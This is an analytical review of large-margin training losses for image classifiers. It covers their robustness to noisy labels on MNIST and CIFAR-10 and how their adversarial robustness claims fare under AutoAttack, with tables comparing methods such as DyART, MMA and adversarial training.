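For the noise tests, Elsayed and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels with other random labels and kept the replacements fixed throughout training. With 80% of the MNIST labels wrong, the l2 margin model reached 96.4% test accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the cross-entropy model, so it made about 41% fewer errors.

Such high accuracy is possible because the wrong labels are spread evenly. A picture of a 7 has the label "7" with probability 20% and each of the other nine labels with probability 8.9%, so the correct label is still more than twice as common as any other.

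On CIFAR-10, the l2 and l-infinity models were 4 to 10 points more accurate than cross-entropy across the noise levels.

Yan and colleagues gave 55,000 of the 60,000 MNIST images a random digit as their label. About a tenth of these random labels were right by chance, so about 17.5% of all labels were correct, making the test nearly as noisy as the 80% case above. The average error was below 10% with their regularizer and above 40% without it. Their implementation of the loss from Elsayed and colleagues also did well, though consistently worse than their regularizer. This is evidence from a second research group that the one-step loss helps with wrong labels.

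### No norm won every test

The table shows for which norms Elsayed and colleagues report a consistent gain over cross-entropy.

| Test | Consistent gain | No consistent gain |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, wrong labels | l1, l2 | l-infinity |
| MNIST, few images | l1, l2, l-infinity | – |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | l2, l-infinity | l1 |
| CIFAR-10, few images | l1, l-infinity | l2 |

On MNIST with wrong labels, the l-infinity model did slightly worse than cross-entropy. Each norm has one case like this, and the geometry gives no way to predict in which setting it will occur.

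The stop-gradient may explain this. It reduces each active margin term to an ordinary logit gap, weighted by one over the gradient's dual norm. In the earlier example of a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 derivatives of size 0.01, the weight is 0.03 for l-infinity, 1.8 for l2 and 100 for l1. Changing the norm therefore also changes the strength of the margin term relative to cross-entropy, by a factor of up to 3,072 at the input. Elsayed and colleagues kept the weight of cross-entropy fixed, so the differences they found between norms may largely reflect how strong the margin term was.

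### Why would a margin loss resist wrong labels?

It is not obvious that larger margins should help with wrong labels. Once a network has fitted a mislabelled image, pushing the boundary away from that image enlarges a region of wrong predictions. If the network hasn't fitted it, the loss treats the image as misclassified and pulls the boundary towards it.

The benefit could come from the neighbouring images. Suppose a mislabelled image has five correctly labelled neighbours at distance 1, and all six are 2 away from the main boundary with the wrong class. The network can fit the wrong label by enclosing the image in a small sphere of radius 0.5, which leaves all six images with a margin of 0.5. Or it can ignore the label, which gives the five neighbours a margin of 2 and the mislabelled image a margin of −2. The total hinge penalty depends on the threshold γ:

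| Threshold | Fit the wrong label | Ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 |

Memorizing the wrong label lowers the loss when the threshold is low, but incurs a large penalty when the threshold is high because the neighbours' margins shrink too. Cross-entropy has no such penalty, since steep enough logits can bring it close to zero for all six images however small their margins are. The very high thresholds that Elsayed and colleagues used could therefore help with wrong labels. However, the example uses true distances, while a one-step loss uses only estimates, so a network could fit the wrong label and still have large estimated margins.

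*The Missing Margin* (Theunissen, Mouton and Davel, 2023) measured how wrong labels affect margins in networks trained with cross-entropy. The study mislabelled 20% of the training images in MNIST or 10% in CIFAR-10, and measured margins by searching for actual boundary points instead of using the linear estimate. Mislabelled images had much smaller margins than correctly labelled images in the same network. The correctly labelled images also had smaller margins than images in a network trained on clean labels.

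They trace this to the distance between images with different labels. If the network has fitted two such images, a boundary has to pass between them, so neither image's margin can exceed the distance between them. On MNIST, wrong labels greatly reduced this limit for many images, mislabelled or not. On CIFAR-10, they affected relatively few images, and the pattern was less clear.

The margin loss produced larger gains in percentage points on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. If neighbours were the whole explanation, it should have helped more on MNIST. However, cross-entropy also made more errors on CIFAR-10, which left more room for improvement.

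### The sum tolerates noise better than the maximum

The CIFAR-10 result may also be explained by how the loss combines the wrong classes. Elsayed and colleagues summed over them on CIFAR-10 and took the maximum on MNIST. A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose the network can't tell apart many similar images of one class, every gradient norm is 1, and the hinge stays active. The other nine logits are equal, and the true class's logit exceeds each of them by a.

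The sum is 9γ − 9a with correct labels and averages 9γ − a when 80% of the labels are wrong. The penalty still falls as the true class's lead grows, because the correct label remains the most common one, but it falls only a ninth as fast.

With the maximum, a correct label costs γ − a and a wrong one costs γ + a. At 80% noise the average is

$$0.2\,(\gamma - a) + 0.8\,(\gamma + a) = \gamma + 0.6a,$$

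which rises with the lead. The maximum thus favours the true class only while fewer than half the labels are wrong. At 80% noise, the MNIST models must have learned the true classes mainly from the added cross-entropy, unless clipping removed enough of the wrong labels from the margin term. That term may have helped only by making individual wrong labels harder to memorize.

High thresholds also matter for the sum. If the hinge reached zero for correctly labelled images, those images would stop contributing, while mislabelled ones would still contribute in the opposite direction. Cross-entropy has this weakness because its gradient vanishes for confident correct predictions but not for confident wrong ones, so wrong labels dominate the updates late in training.

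Yan and colleagues' regularizer doesn't fit this second explanation. It acts on every misclassified image but only a few correctly classified ones per batch, and this alone should encourage the network to fit wrong labels. But the correctly classified images it acts on are those with the smallest margins, which are likely to lie next to an image whose wrong label the network has memorized, so the effect on neighbours could account for their result.

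Elsayed and colleagues also report that adversarial training, another way to move the boundary away from the examples, didn't help with wrong labels or small training sets. This is evidence that distance to the boundary alone doesn't explain the margin loss's gains, though adversarial training doesn't always enlarge margins.

### Could tuning explain the gains?

For MNIST, Elsayed and colleagues tried each model with and without dropout and weight decay, and they also tried two thresholds for the margin models. For each model, they kept the setting with the best accuracy on 5,000 validation images. The margin models had twice as many settings to choose from, but this is unlikely to explain a lead of 2.5 points.

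It matters more whether the validation labels were correct, which they don't state. With 80% of the validation labels wrong, a true lead of 2.5 points would shrink to about 0.3 points, less than the sampling error of 0.6, so the search could barely have separated good settings from bad ones. If the labels were correct, the search relied on 5,000 clean labels that someone with noisy data may not have. The small-data test has a similar problem, because it used 5,000 labelled images to choose settings for a network trained on 68. All the models also trained on the same random draw of 68 images, and a different draw could have changed the size of the gain.

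On CIFAR-10, the margin models also used a lower learning rate than the cross-entropy models (0.001 versus 0.01). Networks often take longer to memorize wrong labels than to learn correct ones. Theunissen and colleagues, for example, trained their MNIST networks for 1,000 epochs to fit mislabelled data, compared with 100 for clean data. A lower learning rate could therefore slow memorization and improve accuracy even if the margin had no effect. The optimizers may have differed too, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a cross-entropy baseline with the same schedule would have shown whether the margin itself helped.

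Yan and colleagues reused the regularizer settings from the full training set for the smaller ones, so separate tuning can't explain why their method needed fewer images. But their baseline was weak. At nearly the same level of label noise, their cross-entropy network had an error of more than 40%, compared with 6.1% for the one used by Elsayed and colleagues. The latter had convolutional layers and tuned regularization, which probably explain most of the difference. Even with clean labels, other regularizers improved fully connected networks by similar amounts. Yan and colleagues report an error of 0.90% for their own method. They cite 1.20% for DropConnect, which randomly removes connections during training, and 0.87% for a network with a support vector machine as its last layer and noise added to the images.

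Neither noise test included a method designed for wrong labels. Elsayed and colleagues call their loss complementary to such methods but didn't test them together. Both sets of experiments are from 2018 and 2019, so they don't show whether a margin loss would improve on the noisy-label and small-data methods of 2025 and 2026.

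## How much robustness did these losses buy on MNIST and CIFAR-10?

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues reported that their loss made networks much more resistant to adversarial attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested the networks only against FGSM and its iterated version. In 2025, Brooks and colleagues used AutoAttack to test a network trained with the one-step loss on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was zero.

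### The 2018 results

Elsayed and colleagues ran each attack as a white-box test, with perturbations computed on the network under test, and as a transferred test, with perturbations computed on a separate network trained with cross-entropy.

The clearest figures come from the tests with transferred attacks. On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.1, the best margin model classified 90% of the images correctly, compared with 67% for the cross-entropy model. On CIFAR-10 with the same limit, the l1 model was about 14 percentage points more accurate than the cross-entropy model. The l1 model's strong result is odd because the attacks limit the l-infinity norm. It may have done well because, with the stop-gradient, the l1 norm gives the margin term the most weight.

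The white-box results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 appear only as plots. On MNIST, all six margin models did much better than cross-entropy, and the l-infinity models did best. On CIFAR-10, the l1 and l-infinity models had a clear advantage.

Exact white-box figures are available for ImageNet. FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.1 left the l1 margin model with 44% accuracy and the cross-entropy model with 33%. A transferred attack did less damage, leaving the margin model with 59%, so this test shows no symptom of gradient masking. But FGSM is a weak attack at this limit. In the ImageNet tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, AutoAttack left an ordinary network with 0% accuracy at only 4/255.

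### What the 2018 attacks could miss

A transferred attack doesn't measure the distance to the boundary. Its perturbations are tailored to the network that produced them, and they probably work better against another cross-entropy network than against a margin network. A margin network could therefore withstand them even if its boundary is no farther away, because that boundary is close in different directions. This may explain part of the 23-point difference on MNIST.

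The white-box attacks have a different weakness. They follow the gradient of the classification loss, but the stop-gradient encourages large logits, which mask that gradient.

Elsayed and colleagues also compared their MNIST models with Madry and colleagues' adversarial training method in a white-box test. One margin model did better than adversarial training, and another came close. The test probably used FGSM, since the additional MNIST plots show only FGSM. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on Madry and colleagues' MNIST network with a perturbation limit of 0.3, and the network still classified 88.5% of the images correctly. No comparable figure exists for the margin models.

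Other researchers soon doubted the 2018 results. Ding and colleagues wrote that methods based on a first-order estimate of the margin had not achieved strong robustness, and blamed their reliance on local information. Xu and colleagues wrote that the estimate was inaccurate and took too much computation, because differentiating it requires second derivatives. The objection about computation doesn't apply to the loss Elsayed and colleagues used, because they avoided second derivatives with a stop-gradient.

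### Taking the losses apart

Brooks and colleagues wanted to know which parts of DyART make it more robust than the one-step loss. They started from the one-step loss and added DyART's components:

- a burn-in period of ordinary training before the margin term begins;
- the exponential penalty in place of the hinge;
- a distance from the FAB search in place of the linear estimate;
- the soft boundary in place of the exact one.

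All the networks were VGG-16s, an older and smaller convolutional architecture than those in the original papers. Brooks and colleagues trained them on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept 5,000 for validation. They tested each network against l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, using AutoAttack and APGD-CE, one of AutoAttack's four components. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that maximizes cross-entropy and adjusts its step size automatically.

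For each version, they searched over training settings and kept two networks, one with the highest validation accuracy on unperturbed images and one with the highest under the APGD-CE attack. The table gives the test accuracy of the second network. λ is the weight of the margin term relative to cross-entropy.

| Training | Unperturbed | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
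| One-step loss, λ = 25 | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| One-step loss with FAB distance | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| One-step loss with FAB distance and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART, λ = 1,000 | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

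Under APGD-CE, the best version of the one-step loss appeared far more robust than DyART. Under AutoAttack, it classified only 13 of the 10,000 test images correctly, while DyART's accuracy was almost the same as under APGD-CE. Training with DyART lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 16 percentage points compared with the undefended network.

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential penalty both greatly improve robustness, but this conclusion rests on APGD-CE alone. The two changes may only have made the networks harder for that attack to search. Selecting the network that best withstands a cross-entropy attack adds to the problem, because it favours networks that mask their gradients. For the version with burn-in, the network selected for ordinary accuracy scored 13.30% under APGD-CE and the one selected for APGD-CE scored 27.64%, but both scored zero under AutoAttack.

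The exponential penalty is also credited with a gain that probably came from raising λ. With λ at 25, replacing the hinge with the exponential slightly lowered the APGD-CE score, and the large gain came only when λ rose to 1,000. The small effect of the replacement is unsurprising, because the exponential acts much like a hinge with DyART's settings. Brooks and colleagues tested the hinge version only with λ from 10 to 25, and the largest value did best.

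### Why the two attacks disagree

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. The gap between the APGD-CE and AutoAttack scores is therefore the share of images on which APGD-CE failed but another attack succeeded. This gap is 49 percentage points for the best one-step version and 0.3 points for DyART.

Croce and Hein designed APGD to remove one cause of failure, a badly chosen step size. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. A better step size doesn't help, though, if cross-entropy gives no useful direction.

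AutoAttack therefore also runs APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the three highest logits in order. If these are 12, 9 and 6, the DLR is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves it at −0.5, while cross-entropy, with only these three classes, falls from 0.05 to about $10^{-13}$. Like the linearized margin, the DLR divides a logit gap by something that grows at the same rate, so inflated logits can't flatten it.

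Inflated logits are not the only reason a cross-entropy attack can fail. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with a linear classifier, where masking is impossible. The true class has the logit −x₂, and two wrong classes have the logits −x₁ and x₁. At the input (0, −1), the logits are 1, 0 and 0. Two perturbations of l2 length 0.8 have these effects:

| Perturbation | True class | Wrong class 1 | Wrong class 2 | Cross-entropy | Label |
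|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | Right |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy ends at the first perturbation and fails, even though the second changes the label. This happens because cross-entropy depends on the total probability of the wrong classes, while the label changes as soon as any one of them has the highest logit. An attack that targets each wrong class separately would find the second perturbation.

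AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss for this reason. Croce and Hein's results let us separate the two causes. The table shows four CIFAR-10 networks. Two are from methods already discussed, one is from Pang and colleagues, and one is from Atzmon and colleagues, whose method increases the distance to a boundary point that may not be the nearest.

| Network | APGD-CE | DLR, untargeted | DLR, targeted | AutoAttack |
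|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (Madry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| MMA | 50.12% | 50.26% | 41.74% | 41.44% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For MMA, changing the loss made no difference, but targeting each wrong class lowered the score by more than 8 percentage points. For the last two networks, most of the drop came from changing the loss. The network from Atzmon and colleagues kept about half of its apparent robustness, so a large gap doesn't rule out real robustness.

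In the one-step networks, the main cause is probably also a failure of the cross-entropy gradient. Targeting alone never lowered the score by more than 12.5 points on the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein attacked at 8/255, and the drop here is 49 points. The stop-gradient provides a mechanism for this failure, and increasing λ from 25 to 1,000 makes the push on the logits 40 times stronger. Still, Brooks and colleagues don't report separate scores for the other three attacks. If APGD with the DLR loss broke the networks, the logit gap still had a useful gradient and inflated logits are the likely cause. If only the random search broke them, the logit gap must have been flat or misleading around the images. A simple check would be to divide the logits by a constant and run APGD-CE again.

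### Why a better distance did not help

The version with FAB distances also scored zero under AutoAttack, even though FAB finds actual boundary points and its distances should be much more accurate than the linear estimate. Its APGD-CE score was lower than that of the plain one-step loss, which may reflect less gradient masking rather than less robustness.

The hinge loss may explain the zero. Below the threshold, the penalty falls at the same rate at every distance, so a more accurate distance changes only which images contribute. The derivative of the distance determines how the boundary moves, and an estimate can equal the true distance but have a derivative with the wrong sign, as in an earlier example. Brooks and colleagues don't give a formula for the derivative of the distance in their FAB versions, but they treat the exact margin gradient as unique to DyART.

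They suspect, by elimination, that this gradient accounts for DyART's result. The one-step version with burn-in, the exponential penalty and λ = 1,000 differs from DyART only in the FAB distance, the soft boundary and the gradient at the boundary. The first two produced no robustness when added to the one-step loss.

The argument is plausible but incomplete. Brooks and colleagues apparently tested the FAB versions with a weight of 25, so they can't rule out that an accurate distance helps when the margin term is stronger. They also didn't train a network that differs from DyART only in where it takes the gradient.

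DyART's other network, the one with the highest ordinary accuracy, classified 84.89% of unperturbed images correctly, but only 18.77% under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack. It had the same loss and gradient formula, with a different learning rate or batch size. Taking the gradient at the boundary therefore does not guarantee robustness, and whether DyART works at all can depend on the training settings.

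Results from Xu and colleagues support the idea that where a loss takes its gradient matters more than how accurate the distance is. They tested two methods that use a rough substitute for the margin to weight each adversarial example. GAIRAT counts the attack steps needed to change the label, and MAIL uses the logit gap. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, GAIRAT scored 38.16%, 15 points below ordinary adversarial training, and MAIL combined with TRADES scored 50.14%, 4 points below TRADES alone. The poor distances reduced robustness, but most of it remained, and both methods still update the weights at perturbed images.

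### How far the 2025 study reaches

Brooks and colleagues tested a reduced form of the original loss. They measured the margin only at the input, whereas the best models in 2018 also used hidden layers, and they included only the wrong class with the highest logit instead of all nine.

Brooks and colleagues wrote their own implementation for a single architecture and report no repeated runs. Their DyART network scored 33.24% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.69% in the original paper without extra data. The original used a much larger network and averaged its weights over training, which they left out to isolate the effect of the loss. The one-step loss might also do better in a larger network. The study didn't include an adversarially trained VGG-16, so it doesn't show how DyART compares with the standard defence on this architecture.

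### What a score of zero can hide

Robust accuracy at 8/255 counts only the images whose margin is larger than 8/255. Suppose an ordinary network's margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2/255 and a loss doubles all of them. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero before and after, but the share of correctly classified images that withstand every perturbation of up to 1/255 rises from 50% to 75%.

Margins this small are realistic, since most of those Xu and colleagues measured in a ResNet-18 after ordinary training were below 4/255. To score above zero at 8/255, the one-step loss would have to more than double the margin of a typical image in such a network. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Elsayed and colleagues, the average estimated distance was only about 43% larger than with cross-entropy. Even if the true distances had grown that much, a margin of 2/255 would have become only 2.9/255.

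The AutoAttack results therefore rule out robustness at the usual limit, but the boundary may still have moved a little. A test at 1/255 or 2/255 could settle this, but Brooks and colleagues tested only at 8/255. Xu and colleagues also compared methods at 2/255, where DyART scored 79.21%, adversarial training 79.08% and MMA 74.24%.

### Where the methods rank on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) is a public ranking of robust networks. It scores each network with AutoAttack and replaces the score if an attack designed for that network lowers it. Its downloadable collection has 76 CIFAR-10 networks for l-infinity perturbations of 8/255, the newest from 2024. The full leaderboard has a few more.

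| Rank | Training | Network | Unperturbed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best entry, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 10 | Adversarial, with generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 18 | DyART, with generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| 64 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 71 | Adversarial | ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 49.25% |
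| 75 | MMA | WideResNet-28-4 | 84.36% | 41.44% |
| 76 | Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |

Without generated images in its training data, DyART would rank much lower, at about 59th. The fairest comparison is with the tenth-place network, which has the same architecture and was also trained on generated images. Xu and colleagues took their extra data from the paper that presented that network, though the number of images may differ. The tenth-place network, which used adversarial training, was 3.4 points more robust than DyART but 1.3 points less accurate on unperturbed images.

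MMA ranks last among the defended networks. Its score under AutoAttack is almost 6 points lower than the one Ding and colleagues measured with their own attacks. Its small architecture also puts it at a disadvantage in this ranking, but Xu and colleagues found that it scored 9 points below adversarial training on identical networks.

No network trained with the one-step loss appears in the collection or in the set of more than 50 networks that Croce and Hein attacked in 2020.

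### The missing tests on MNIST and at hidden layers

Researchers have tested other margin methods thoroughly on MNIST. At the standard l-infinity limit of 0.3, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to measure a robust accuracy of 91.40% for MMA and 88.50% for the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. The most robust network in their comparison scored 93.96% under AutoAttack and had a proven minimum of 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

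These tests also show why gradient attacks alone are a poor check on MNIST. MMA's accuracy was between 94.58% and 95.37% under the three gradient-based attacks, but 91.42% under Square, which uses random search. Another MNIST defence, by Taghanaki and colleagues, scored 30.50% under APGD-CE and zero under AutoAttack. The one-step loss has been tested on MNIST only with FGSM and iterated FGSM, and its best-known result, the 90% under a transferred attack, is for a perturbation limit of 0.1.

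The hidden-layer version appears to have no published AutoAttack result on either dataset. It did better than the input-only version in 2018, so the zeros from the 2025 study may not apply to it. There is some reason to expect a similar outcome, though, because with the stop-gradient, adding hidden layers mainly changes how strongly the loss pushes on the logit gap. When Brooks and colleagues made the input term 40 times stronger, the AutoAttack score rose only from 0% to 0.13%.
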